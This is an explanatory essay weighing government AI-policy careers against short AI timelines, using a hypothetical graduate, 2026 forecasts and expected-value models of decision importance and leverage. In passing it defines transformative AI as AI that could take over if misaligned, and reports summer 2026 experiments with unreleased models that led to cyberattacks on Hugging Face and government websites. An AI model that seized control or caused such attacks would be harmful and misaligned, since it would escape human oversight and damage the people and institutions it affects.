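# Whether government policy careers pay off before transformative AI arrives

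## Government policy careers, transformative AI and when it may arrive

Government work is one of the best-established careers for people who want to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Governments can restrict chip sales, require tests of new models, fund research and negotiate with other countries, and the officials who draft these measures have considerable influence over what they contain. But officials usually need years, perhaps ten, to reach a post with much authority, and a growing number of forecasters expect AI that could change civilisation to arrive before then. So it is no longer obvious that such a career would help in time.

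Tess, a hypothetical graduate, finishes a master's degree in public policy in 2026 with three job offers. The first is a junior analyst's post at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Department of Commerce that controls exports of advanced AI chips. The second is a policy fellowship in a senator's office. Policy fellowships are funded placements, usually of one or two years, in a legislature, agency or think tank. The third is a job at an advocacy group that lobbies for AI safety laws. At the Bureau, after a decade of promotions, she might run the office that writes the chip rules. The fellowship would end in 2027 or 2028, with no guaranteed job afterwards. At the advocacy group, she would be talking to congressional staff within weeks, but as an outsider with no authority.

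### The kinds of post

Most people in US federal agencies are civil servants, government employees who keep their posts when the administration changes. They turn laws and presidential orders into rules, and much of a policy's effect comes from how they interpret and enforce it. Political appointees rank above them, are chosen by the administration and normally leave with it. Congressional staff work for a member or a committee. They draft bills, prepare hearings and brief the member, and they almost always have to pick a party and stay with it. Think-tank analysts work outside government, write research and recommendations, and have influence only as far as officials trust them.

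Getting a government job also takes time. According to *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, agency applicants often wait months to hear anything, and many of the relevant posts require a security clearance, which can take from months to more than a year. Fellowships bypass much of the normal hiring process. Jobs in Congress often require only a bachelor's degree and may let people rise faster, though interns there spend much of the day answering phones. A year spent waiting for a clearance matters little over a forty-year career but a lot if most of the important decisions fall within the next three years.

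In the United Kingdom, permanent civil servants hold more senior posts. Career officials run the departments under ministers who sit in Parliament, and each minister brings only a few special advisers, who leave when the minister does. A British Tess could therefore get close to the top of a department without joining a party, but she would have fewer chances to enter at that level from outside when a government changes. In the European Union, the Commission drafts nearly all legislation, and its permanent officials, many of whom enter through competitive examinations, do most of that work. Each commissioner also has a small private office of political advisers, and members of the European Parliament hire their own assistants.

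In any of these places, Tess would build career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that make later work more effective. She would also climb a career ladder, a sequence of posts in which each one normally opens the way to the next, with most authority at the top. The White House is near the top of such a ladder. Few people start there, and most arrive after years in Congress, agencies or think tanks. The difference between career capital and a place on the ladder matters when time is short, because only career capital carries over to a new employer. Four years at the Bureau would teach Tess export law, which she could use at a think tank or a Senate committee. They would also give her a grade and a place in the queue for promotion, but she would lose most of that by leaving. 80,000 Hours advises beginners to put career capital ahead of AI-specific work, then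 to "cash out" later in more targeted jobs, which assumes that they will still have time to do so.

### Milestones

Transformative AI is AI able to change civilisation, for example by doubling the pace of science or by being able to take over if misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend). The philosopher Toby Ord uses a threshold like this for career planning, reasoning that most plans should produce results before it and that events will probably disrupt those that mature later. Automated AI research is a narrower milestone, reached when AI systems can do all the research and development needed to build better AI. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University, describes AI systems as already integral to the research pipeline at leading companies, which some observers take as a sign that full automation is on the way.

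The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, divides the path into more stages. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, apply a similar test to research. A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher once it would rather have only its automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. A later stage is AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

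Even a single forecaster's dates for these milestones differ by years. In the spring of 2026, the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, was mid-2028 for the Automated Coder and 2030 for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything.

People disagree about how long the last step takes. If AI that can do AI research soon builds AI that can do everything else, the milestones arrive close together and the distinction hardly affects Tess. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, reports the usual objection that fields outside AI research need data nobody can collect quickly, so progress could stall after AI research is automated. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats this autumn's evidence as a strong reason to expect automated AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect runaway progress after it.

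For a policy career, another milestone may matter more than any of these. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things people mean by "timelines", including the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change how things play out. An official's work has to take effect before then. That point could come well before any visible upheaval, since a company might automate its research in secret, or well after the first automated AI researcher if governments keep control of what happens next.

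### Forecasts as of December 2026

An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the year in which a stated level of AI arrives. Forecasters often shorten it to a single year, which leaves out most of the information. Kokotajlo's spring distribution for AI at the level of top experts peaked in 2028, but it gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and its middle 80% ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. The rows below show forecasts made in different months about different milestones, so they are not directly comparable.

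| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Spring 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 28% in the current presidential term (to January 2029), 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, 24% later |
| Toby Ord | Spring 2026 | Transformative AI | About 20% within five years; median 2038; middle 80% from 3 to 100 years away |
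| Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research | Spring 2026 | Automated AI research | 25% by about September 2028; 50% by about March 2031 |
| Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027, absent a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo | 10 November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, depending on the author |
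| Mowshowitz | 18 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | 25 November 2026 | "Minimal AGI", roughly AI that can do the cognitive work a typical person can | 65% before 2028 (provisional) |

Legg's and Kokotajlo's forecasts differ partly because Legg's bar is the typical person and Kokotajlo's is the top expert. That can't explain why Kokotajlo's own forecasts differ between spring and November. Even the November update's most cautious author gives expert-level AI a better chance of arriving before 2028 than Kokotajlo had given it of arriving before January 2029.

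The new evidence came mostly from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on access to internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. They then tried several simple extrapolations, which mostly put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

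Outsiders cannot check how METR's estimate follows from its evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Tadepalli disputes how much of the speed-up can be attributed to AI, since Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments as they became more productive, and that alone would speed up their work. Anthropic staff reported in polls that AI made them as much as 12 times faster, but on the model Tadepalli uses, even a true sevenfold speed-up would imply that the company would sooner fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a question of this kind, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their headcount, or 30% of their team's computing power, to use frontier AI rather than an older model, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. This is a good argument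 against reading the polls literally, but a weaker one against METR's headline figure, since METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

METR's other November result concerns time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon on METR's mostly software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold each year. It was about an hour in March 2025 and now reaches up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If Tess took a two-year fellowship and the trend held throughout, the length of software task that models can manage would grow from about three working days to more than a working year by the time she finished.

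Much of the disagreement is about whether that trend carries over to other tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, citing *MIT Technology Review*, that METR also asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares the trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google and finds that extrapolations from METR's chart overstate the task lengths there by factors of 33 and 41. At the current doubling time, a 33-fold gap amounts to a lag of about 18 months. Naam's stronger objection is that the gap is growing, which would make the lag lengthen over time rather than stay fixed.

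Forecasters also change their minds often, which matters to someone choosing a job. Greenblatt's median for automated AI research was January 2032 at the start of 2025, January 2034 later that year, and early 2031 by the following spring. Both shifts happened within the time a slow security clearance can take. In April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt nearly doubled the probability of automated AI research by the end of 2028, from around 15% to a bit below 30%. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported in August that their timelines had become only slightly shorter, less than three months before the November jump. The forecasts still have value, but these changes are a reason to distrust a career plan that works only if one of them is right. Mowshowitz thinks it is clearly a mistake to give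 superintelligence in 2027 a negligible chance, but also calls betting everything on that year a bad plan.

Suppose the Bureau post takes ten years to lead anywhere important, so that Tess gets real authority in 2036. Kokotajlo's spring figures give a 76% chance that expert-level AI will have arrived by January 2037, and the November update raises that chance. Ord's figures give slightly better than even odds that transformative AI will not have arrived by then. Both numbers leave out a deliberate slowdown in AI development, which a policy career might help bring about. Lifland and colleagues assume no such slowdown in their forecast, and a law or treaty that imposed one would delay AI's arrival.

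### What the payoff depends on

Tess's choice depends both on when transformative AI arrives and on how much influence she would have in each year before then. At the Bureau, she would have almost none for years and then possibly a lot. In the senator's office, she would have a modest amount almost immediately. At the advocacy group, her influence would depend on what her arguments and contacts could achieve from outside government.

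Influence matters more in some years than in others. A junior aide in the month when Congress writes its main AI law may matter more than a senior official in a year when AI policy doesn't change. A period's decision importance is its share of all the decisions that matter for how AI turns out. Trevor Levin's DIAL distribution reweights decision importance by leverage, which is how much a given amount of work changes the outcome if transformative AI arrives at a given time. Leverage could be high if transformative AI arrives early, because few people are working on the problem and little is in place, or low, because there is no time for the work to take effect.

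The government may also no longer be making the important decisions by the time Tess is senior enough to influence them. She could reach the top of her office in 2036 and find that the chip rules hardly matter, because a company's AI systems had been designing their successors for years or because a handful of people in the White House and the labs were making the real decisions. She could also find that governments had taken more control by then and that her office mattered more than it ever had. Her choice of job does little to change which of these happens, or when the big decisions are made. It mostly affects how much influence she will have at each date, and she has to choose without knowing which dates will matter.

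## The argument that a ten-year career ladder ends too late

If Tess joins the Bureau, she accepts several years with little say in return for real authority around 2036. Many people who expect transformative AI before then think this is a bad trade. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Influence in government comes mostly with seniority.
2. Reaching a senior post takes about ten years.
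3. The decisions that matter most for how AI turns out come sooner than that.
4. Once those decisions are past, the rank, contacts and expertise that an official has built up lose most of their value.
5. So someone who starts climbing now spends the early years for nothing.

The premises may be only partly true, in which case the conclusion is too. If half of the important decisions come before Tess is senior, she will still be senior for the other half.

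### How long seniority takes

The people who run federal programmes, just below the political appointees, belong to the Senior Executive Service. It had 6,647 members in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Senior Executive Service* (2026), or about one in 300 federal civilian employees. About 90% are career officials, whom agencies select competitively for their leadership and management skills.

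The promotion rules alone mean that a graduate needs several years to reach that level. Someone with a master's degree usually starts at grade 9 of a 15-grade pay scale, and federal rules have long made most employees wait a year before each promotion. The usual path from grade 9 to grade 15 takes five promotions, so even an official promoted as soon as the rules allow would need five years to reach grade 15, which is still below the executive service. Most people climb more slowly, because a promotion also requires a vacancy. Ten years is a round number for a fairly fast career, not a measured average.

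Getting hired and gaining job protection also take time. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the average federal hire took 101 days in the 2024 fiscal year, and the current administration has told agencies to get below 80. New employees then serve a probationary period of one or two years with limited job protection. If Tess applies in January 2027 for a post that needs a clearance, and the clearance adds a year, she would start in the spring of 2028 and finish probation in 2029 or 2030. Last spring, Greenblatt forecast a 25% chance of automated AI research by about September 2028, a few months after she would start.

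Those first years have also become riskier. In *Executive Actions Reshaped Probationary Employment Rules and Reduced Staff Levels* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that many agencies have cut probationary staff since January 2025. New supervisors and managers are also on probation, so Tess's first promotion to management could put her at risk again.

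All this describes the climb through the civil service, which is the slowest route. Political appointees can enter near the top from outside, though they almost always need ties to the party in power. Even White House offices take some people through fellowships. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* points out that decision makers often defer to agency employees and congressional staff, which gives some fairly junior people influence long before they have authority. The first premise is therefore stronger as a claim about who signs off on a rule than as a claim about who shapes its contents.

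### Steady and concentrated impact

In August 2026 Peter Wildeford, who works on chip export policy, argued against long preparation in *Policy career planning in the age of imminent superintelligence*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can. Wildeford observes that nearly all career advice assumes a field will look much the same after six years of training as it did before. In this "normal mode", a person earns about two "impact points" a year for thirty years or more, perhaps rising slightly with seniority. A few unproductive years at the start reduce the total only slightly, and credentials that improve all the later years are well worth having.

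In "superintelligence mode", a handful of short periods may account for the large majority of a career's impact, and nobody can reliably predict when they will come. Wildeford thinks AI systems will probably be able to automate AI research fully in around four years, and gives about a 10% chance that this becomes possible within one year. The outcome could be anything from an agreement to hold off to human extinction, and in any case the world would be too strange to plan a career around. The next one to four years are therefore critical, and leave time for only a few more big bets. Spending six years on a PhD before doing anything useful, which is "perfectly defensible" in normal mode, "seems insane" in superintelligence mode.

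At two points a year, a steady thirty-year career is worth 60 points. A six-year PhD leaves 24 working years, so it breaks even if it makes the holder 25% more effective in each of them, which a good PhD might well do. But if four-fifths of the 60 points fall in the first four years, and the remaining 12 are spread evenly over the other 26, the PhD student misses the 48 early points and about one of the later ones. To catch up, they would have to be more than five times as effective afterwards, and no plausible degree would do that. The four-fifths figure is only an illustration of "the large majority".

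Wildeford's model for a critical period is March 2020, when governments suddenly had to respond to COVID. Some of the people who mattered most then had spent years writing pandemic plans, while others had no special preparation but were well placed and reacted quickly. They were not necessarily the most credentialed epidemiologists. Wildeford therefore recommends doing ordinary policy work now while building the relationships and flexibility to act when a crisis comes. Wildeford also advises running many small experiments, retrying things that failed a few months ago, rethinking plans often and studying people who became influential within a year or two of entering the field. Wildeford has seen many people go from knowing very little to being a top expert in some niche within 12 months, but someone in Wildeford's position is more likely to meet the newcomers who succeeded than the ones who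 didn't.

The COVID example also doesn't support a rule against slow careers. The people with finished pandemic plans had spent years on work that looked unimportant at the time, often in the sort of institution Tess is thinking of joining. If nobody can say when the critical periods will come, there are good reasons to already be working in government. So the post is a much better argument against spending six years outside government than against taking a government job.

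### Whether the decisions come first

How much Tess would miss depends on when the important decisions are made, rather than when the technology arrives. In *Timelines to what?*, Trevor Levin reports estimates of decision importance that Greenblatt endorsed in a conversation: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after 2036. By these estimates, Tess would miss 60% of what mattered if she gained authority only at the end of 2036, which supports the premise that most of the important decisions come sooner. But the 40% that remains is substantial, even though Greenblatt's median date for automated AI research is years before 2036.

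Important decisions can come after the technology arrives because powerful AI creates new ones. Levin expects some of the most important choices to fall shortly before or after AI becomes able to threaten human survival. If people get through that period, they must then decide what to do with the technology. Leicht's *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* places the most important period between the widespread, disruptive use of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the arrival of superintelligence. Leicht thinks this period will probably last years at least, because economic frictions, missing breakthroughs and the time it takes to build computing capacity will slow progress, but makes an exception for readers who expect a rapid intelligence explosion, for whom the period would hardly exist.

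A deliberate slowdown would give Tess more time in authority before superintelligence arrives. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Kokotajlo's team, describes what its members think should happen. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China strike a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade. Tess would have several years of authority before then, in an office that would presumably have a lot to enforce. But the people who negotiate the deal need their posts well before 2036.

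These are all rough judgements, and Greenblatt's percentages and Wildeford's one to four years predate November's shift towards earlier forecasts. On present evidence, the premise is more likely true than false for a ten-year climb. If Greenblatt's numbers are right, well over half of the decisions would still be to come after a five-year climb.

### Expertise that goes out of date

A second part of the argument is that knowledge of AI policy goes out of date faster than anyone can accumulate it, which would worry Tess even if she rose quickly. Wildeford's version is that a person's body of work may become obsolete faster than it compounds.

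In the summer of 2026, for example, AI companies ran badly designed experiments that led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) stress in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the models involved had not been released. Safeguards on public release therefore could not have prevented the damage. By October, the policy problem also included how companies develop and test models, a new subject for specialists in release rules to learn.

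Proposals can also fall behind before they become law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had supported transparency laws, chip export controls and data collection on AI's effects on jobs. By June 2026 he was calling these "not enough" in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). He complains that Congress can take several years to act, while AI can go from an amusing toy to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the same time. A congressional aide could spend those years mastering a bill and then find that it addresses the wrong systems.

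In a simple model, experience is worth less when knowledge goes out of date faster. Suppose that each year an official learns one unit of useful knowledge and a fixed share of what she already knows becomes useless. If the share is 10%, she has about 6.5 units after ten years, while a colleague who has just finished a first year has one. If the share is half, she has 1.5 units after two years and can never have more than two. After ten years she then knows only about twice as much as the newcomer, so her much higher rank is a weaker reason to expect good decisions from her.

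In this model expertise stops growing but never shrinks. It would go out of date faster than it accumulates only if something made a large part of it obsolete at once, as the summer's incidents may have done for some specialists. Nobody seems to have measured how fast expertise goes out of date, and the rate must vary a lot between kinds of knowledge. 80,000 Hours says government AI work requires knowledge of the subject, knowledge of how the institutions work, and skill at building relationships. Of these, the subject changes fastest. The United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, tightened the restrictions in 2023 and 2024, and loosened them late in 2025, as Wildeford recounts in a separate comment. An official who learned the technical limits in 2022 would have had to relearn them each time, but her knowledge of how to draft a rule and get other agencies to agree to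 it would have stayed useful much longer.

Contacts can lose their value too. 80,000 Hours warns that the most important people in AI policy may change from one year to the next, and that its recommendations about agencies and roles go out of date quickly.

Fast change can also make old work useful again. Wildeford expects that a pitch officials ignored in March 2026 might succeed in August because the audience has changed. This helps people who saved a good proposal, but hurts veterans whose experience has convinced them that nobody will ever agree to it.

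The fourth premise is a stronger claim, that rank and contacts become nearly worthless once the main decisions have been made. Whether this is true depends on how much control governments keep.

### Who should worry

Even if all four premises hold, the early years are wasted only if a junior official achieves nothing except progress towards the next job. Tess's first six years at the Bureau would run to the end of 2032, and on Greenblatt's estimates 40% of all decision importance falls by then. If her work improved chip rules even slightly during those years, some of the payoff would come before she had any seniority. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, a podcast interview from May 2026, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours suggests asking when one's own impact will peak rather than exactly when AGI will arrive. For Tess, that means comparing what she would be doing each year with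 what she could be doing instead, because a slow start is a mistake only if she has a better use for those years.

The argument is strongest against plans whose early years actually produce little. A six-year PhD is the clearest case, unless the research itself helps. A two-year master's degree is a smaller risk. Levin is on a four-year leave from a master's and probably won't go back, but doesn't tell everyone to skip theirs. A graduate degree is required or strongly preferred for many senior government roles, so someone who skips one to start sooner may find later promotions harder to get if AI takes longer than expected.

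Junior civil service posts pay a salary and teach useful things, but promotion is slow and the work is usually carrying out policies that other people have chosen, so 80,000 Hours generally advises against them as a first step. Its *Why AGI could be here soon* advises people starting out to take an entry-level job or fellowship straight away if they can, and otherwise to spend one to three years preparing, which is much shorter than a ten-year ladder.

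Most of the argument doesn't apply to people who are already senior. An executive with fifteen years in the Commerce Department has already built her authority, and resigning wouldn't give her those years back. Her authority is more valuable if the important decisions come soon. 80,000 Hours makes an exception for people like her, and for outsiders with a lot of relevant career capital. An experienced chip engineer, for example, might enter at a level that would take Tess most of a decade to reach. But the knowledge of either could become outdated. An executive who learned AI policy in 2023 and then stopped following it could have enough authority in 2027 but use it on the wrong problem.

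## Calculating a career's expected effect across arrival dates

Tess can put rough numbers on the trade between a slow start and later authority. She divides the future into periods and estimates three things for each: its decision importance, its leverage, and how much influence she would have in it. She multiplies the three and adds up the results:

$$V = \sum_t d_t \, \ell_t \, x_t$$

Here $d_t$ is the decision importance of period $t$, $\ell_t$ is its leverage and $x_t$ is her influence. If 25% of decision importance falls in 2029–2032, leverage is 1 and her influence is 2, that period adds 50 points. The units of influence are arbitrary, so the total is only useful for comparing one career with another.

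Her influence in each period has to be an average over the ways her career might go, including the bad ones, weighted by their likelihood. If she has an even chance of getting a post worth 5, her expected influence is 2.5 plus half the influence she would have without the post.

### Why a median date misleads

In *Timelines to what?*, Trevor Levin compares two options for a hypothetical student, who can start an entry-level policy job in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's in public policy. Levin assumes that the student achieves nothing while studying, and that the degree makes the student 40% more effective in every year from 2029 to 2036 but makes no difference after that, when the rest of the CV matters more.

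Suppose the student treats their median date for transformative AI, the end of 2033, as a deadline. Starting work now gives seven useful years. Getting the degree first leaves five years at 1.4 times the impact, which also comes to seven, so the options are equal.

But a median is only the date by which AI has a 50% chance of arriving. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI arrives at the end of 2028, a 25% chance that it arrives at the end of 2033, and a 50% chance that it arrives after 2036. The median is still the end of 2033. Counting work up to 2036, the job gives an average of 7.25 years' worth of impact and the degree gives 7.35, so the degree is slightly better, as it is when Levin uses a full distribution. If 20 percentage points move from 2033 to 2028, the median stays the same, but the degree now gives 5.95 and the job 6.25.

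Kokotajlo's forecast from last spring had a median of 2030. A student who treated the end of that year as a deadline would get four years from the job and the equivalent of 2.8 from the degree, which is 30% less. If the student instead uses the whole forecast, and assumes that AI arrives on average halfway through whichever presidential term it comes in, the job is worth about 5.1 years and the degree about 4.8. The degree is then only about 7% worse, because the forecast has a long tail of later dates that give the degree time to make up for the time it takes.

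An adviser at 80,000 Hours made a similar point about PhDs in January 2023, in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*. Forecasters on the site Metaculus then gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029, when a six-year PhD would end, and a 9% chance that it already existed by the question's definition. Excluding that 9%, a six-year delay kept 41/91, or 45%, of the career's value, and would be worth it if the PhD made the holder a little over twice as effective. Someone who planned only by the median forecast, July 2027, would have rejected the PhD because it would end 18 months too late.

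That calculation favors the PhD by counting a career in full if it begins before AGI arrives, even if AGI arrives a year later. But it also undervalues the PhD by assuming that PhD students produce nothing and that work done after AGI is useless, which the adviser thought very unlikely.

### Levin's DIAL distribution

Levin next replaces the date of arrival with decision importance, using the percentages that Greenblatt endorsed. The job now scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points through the end of 2036. The degree scores nothing before 2029 and 1.4 × 45 = 63 points from then through the end of 2036. The 40% of importance that falls after 2036 adds the same amount to both, so the degree comes out 3 points ahead.

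Leverage reverses this, because Levin counts work three times as much if transformative AI arrives before 2029 as if it arrives in 2029–2036, and a third as much if it arrives after 2036. Multiplying decision importance by these weights and rescaling the results to total 100% gives the DIAL distribution.

| Period | Decision importance | Leverage | DIAL weight | Impact with job now | Impact with degree first |
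|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% | 1 | 0 |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% | 1 | 1.4 |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% | 1 | 1.4 |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% | Same | Same |

On these weights, the degree scores about 61 and the job about 87. To break even, the degree would have to double the student's yearly impact, or the student would need to have 60% as much impact while studying as in the job. The degree would still score lower even if the 40% boost were permanent instead of ending in 2036. Levin concludes that it's better to start work immediately, even if one is less effective.

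The multipliers are the weakest part of this calculation. They come from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Levin calls this a crude repurposing and says the numbers may well be totally wrong, though the arguments for raising the ratios seem about as good as those for lowering them. Levin justifies the early bonus by arguing that the problem is now more neglected and easier to target. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) counters that later arrival gives people more time to build resources and understanding.

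The job beats the degree even with much smaller multipliers than Levin's, though. The degree gains 0.4 × 45 = 18 points after 2028 and loses 15 points before then, so any pre-2029 multiplier above 1.2 favors the job. The multiplier for the years after 2036 doesn't affect the comparison, because both options do equally well in those years. If the other inputs are right, someone who thinks early work counts for at least a quarter more than later work should take the job.

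The result is just as sensitive to the decision-importance figures. If leverage is equal in every period, and any importance added before 2029 is taken proportionally from the later periods, the degree comes out ahead only when less than about 17.5% of decision importance falls before 2029. Greenblatt put that share at 15%, but in April, writing for Redwood Research, he called a related set of guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning that they change on further thought. Such guesses could easily shift by three percentage points. Lifland and colleagues have since moved their capability forecasts by far more than that. Decision importance need not have moved as far, but it would be surprising if it hadn't moved at all. If 30% of it falls before 2029, the degree loses by about 52 to 67, even with equal leverage.

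Levin credits the job with all of the importance before 2029, but some of the important decisions were made in 2026, before the student could start. Correcting for this helps the degree. If a third of the 15% is already gone, the pre-2029 multiplier has to exceed 1.8 to reverse the result, and Levin's multiplier of 3 is still well above that.

Slow hiring matters more. Assuming important decisions are spread evenly within each period, a job that needs a security clearance and starts only in April 2028 scores about 60 points on the DIAL weights, and the degree scores about 61. But the degree's score assumes that the graduate starts work in January 2029 without a wait. If the graduate also waits 15 months, the degree scores only about 50, again less than the job. So a master's looks reasonable only if the student can get through the hiring process while still enrolled.

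The DIAL distribution also mixes two kinds of date. Leverage depends on when AI arrives, while decision importance depends on when people make the decisions. Multiplying them period by period treats every decision made before 2029 as if AI were about to arrive, although a law passed in 2028 could matter for AI that arrives in 2040. A more careful formula keeps the dates apart:

$$V = \sum_a p_a \, \ell_a \sum_t d_{t \mid a} \, x_t$$

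Here $p_a$ is the chance that AI arrives in period $a$, and $d_{t \mid a}$ is the share of important decisions that falls in period $t$ if it does. This calculation requires a guess for every pair of periods, while Levin's requires only two short lists, and the extra detail probably wouldn't change the answer about the degree. If a third of the importance before 2029 belonged to worlds where AI arrives after 2036, the early years would count for about 32 points before rescaling, down from 45 but still far more than the 18 that the degree gains.

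### The ten-year ladder

A master's takes two years. Working her way up at the Bureau would take Tess ten, but it would also increase her influence much more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the advocacy group would give her an influence of 1 throughout, while the Bureau would give her 0.2 as a junior official until the end of 2036 and 5 after that.

Another input is *g*, the chance that government still makes the important decisions after 2036. An advocate who lobbies officials depends on this as much as an official does, so *g* multiplies the expected effect of the later years in both careers.

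Measured by plain decision importance, advocacy is worth 60 + 40*g* and the Bureau is worth 12 + 200*g*, so the Bureau is worth more if *g* is above 0.3. At *g* = 0.5, the Bureau is worth 112 and advocacy is worth 80, even though Tess has hardly any influence until 2037.

On the DIAL weights, advocacy is worth about 87 + 13*g* and the Bureau about 17 + 65*g*. At *g* = 0.5, the Bureau is worth about 50 and advocacy about 94. Even if government is certain to stay in charge (*g* = 1), the Bureau is worth about 82 and advocacy about 100. The two would be equal at *g* = 1 only if Tess's senior influence were about 6.4.

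More generally, the ladder wins if *g* is above

$$g^* = \frac{E\,(1-j)}{L\,(s-1)}$$

where *E* and *L* are the total weights before and after she becomes senior, *j* is her junior influence and *s* is her senior influence. The top of the fraction is what she gives up early and the bottom is what she gains later. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption changed | *g* needed on plain importance | *g* needed on DIAL weights |
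|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | Cannot win |
| Junior influence 0.5, not 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| Senior influence 10, not 5 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Senior influence 3, not 5 | 0.60 | Cannot win |
| Senior from 2033, not 2037 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Advocate's influence rises to 2 after 2036 | 0.40 | Cannot win |
| 30% of decision importance before 2029 | 0.41 | Cannot win |

In the row where she is senior from 2033, *g* is the chance that government still decides from 2033 on. This should be higher than the chance for the years after 2036.

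At least on the DIAL weights, getting Tess promoted four years sooner helps the ladder more than doubling her senior influence does. It moves a fifth of all decision importance from her junior years into her senior ones, and the discount that Levin applies after 2036 doesn't affect those years. Unlike when AI arrives, when she is promoted is also partly within her control, since she can choose an office with vacancies above her or move between employers.

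Leverage counts against the ten-year ladder mainly through the discount on work after 2036, which makes no difference to the two-year master's. If Tess keeps that discount but drops the threefold bonus before 2029, the ladder needs *g* above 0.9. If she keeps the bonus and drops the discount, it needs only 0.45. Most arguments about leverage concentrate on the next few years, but someone considering a long ladder has more reason to ask how valuable work will be after 2036.

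The table also assumes that Tess is certain to reach a senior post. Suppose that only half of the people who start the climb get there and the others stay at 0.2. The average senior influence is then 2.6, and on plain importance the ladder needs *g* above 0.75. If only a quarter get there, the average is 1.4 and the ladder cannot win. Her chance of reaching a senior post may therefore be the most important number for Tess to find out, since only about one in 300 federal employees is in the Senior Executive Service. Her own odds are below 100%, but they must be much better than one in 300, because most federal employees aren't policy graduates trying to reach the top.

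Views on timing differ enough to change the result by themselves. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) puts the median date for superintelligence, without a slowdown, at perhaps early 2028, and argues that most non-technical AI safety people are pursuing plans unlikely to pay off within the next 6 to 12 months. It gives no decision-importance figures, but someone who shares its view might put half of all importance before 2029. Scaling down the later periods to match leaves about 24% after 2036, and without leverage multipliers the ladder would then need *g* above about 0.65. With Greenblatt's original 15%, and still no multipliers, it would need only 0.3.

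### A model in which the slow path wins

A first-year university student did a similar calculation for two paths into AI safety and got the opposite answer. One path is to sprint into technical research, and the other is to stay in school, build foundations and perhaps help the field grow. The student assumed that short and medium timelines are equally likely. The sprint produces 5 units of impact if timelines are short and 2 if they are medium, because the sprinter has used up savings and energy without building deep foundations. Staying in school produces nothing if timelines are short and 50 units if they are medium.

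The sprint is therefore worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5, and the slow path is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 50 = 25. Even with an 80% chance of short timelines, the slow path is worth 10 and the sprint 4.4. The sprint is worth more only when that chance exceeds about 91%. The student says the numbers are made up, but concludes that people should consider how much they could achieve in each world as well as how likely each world is.

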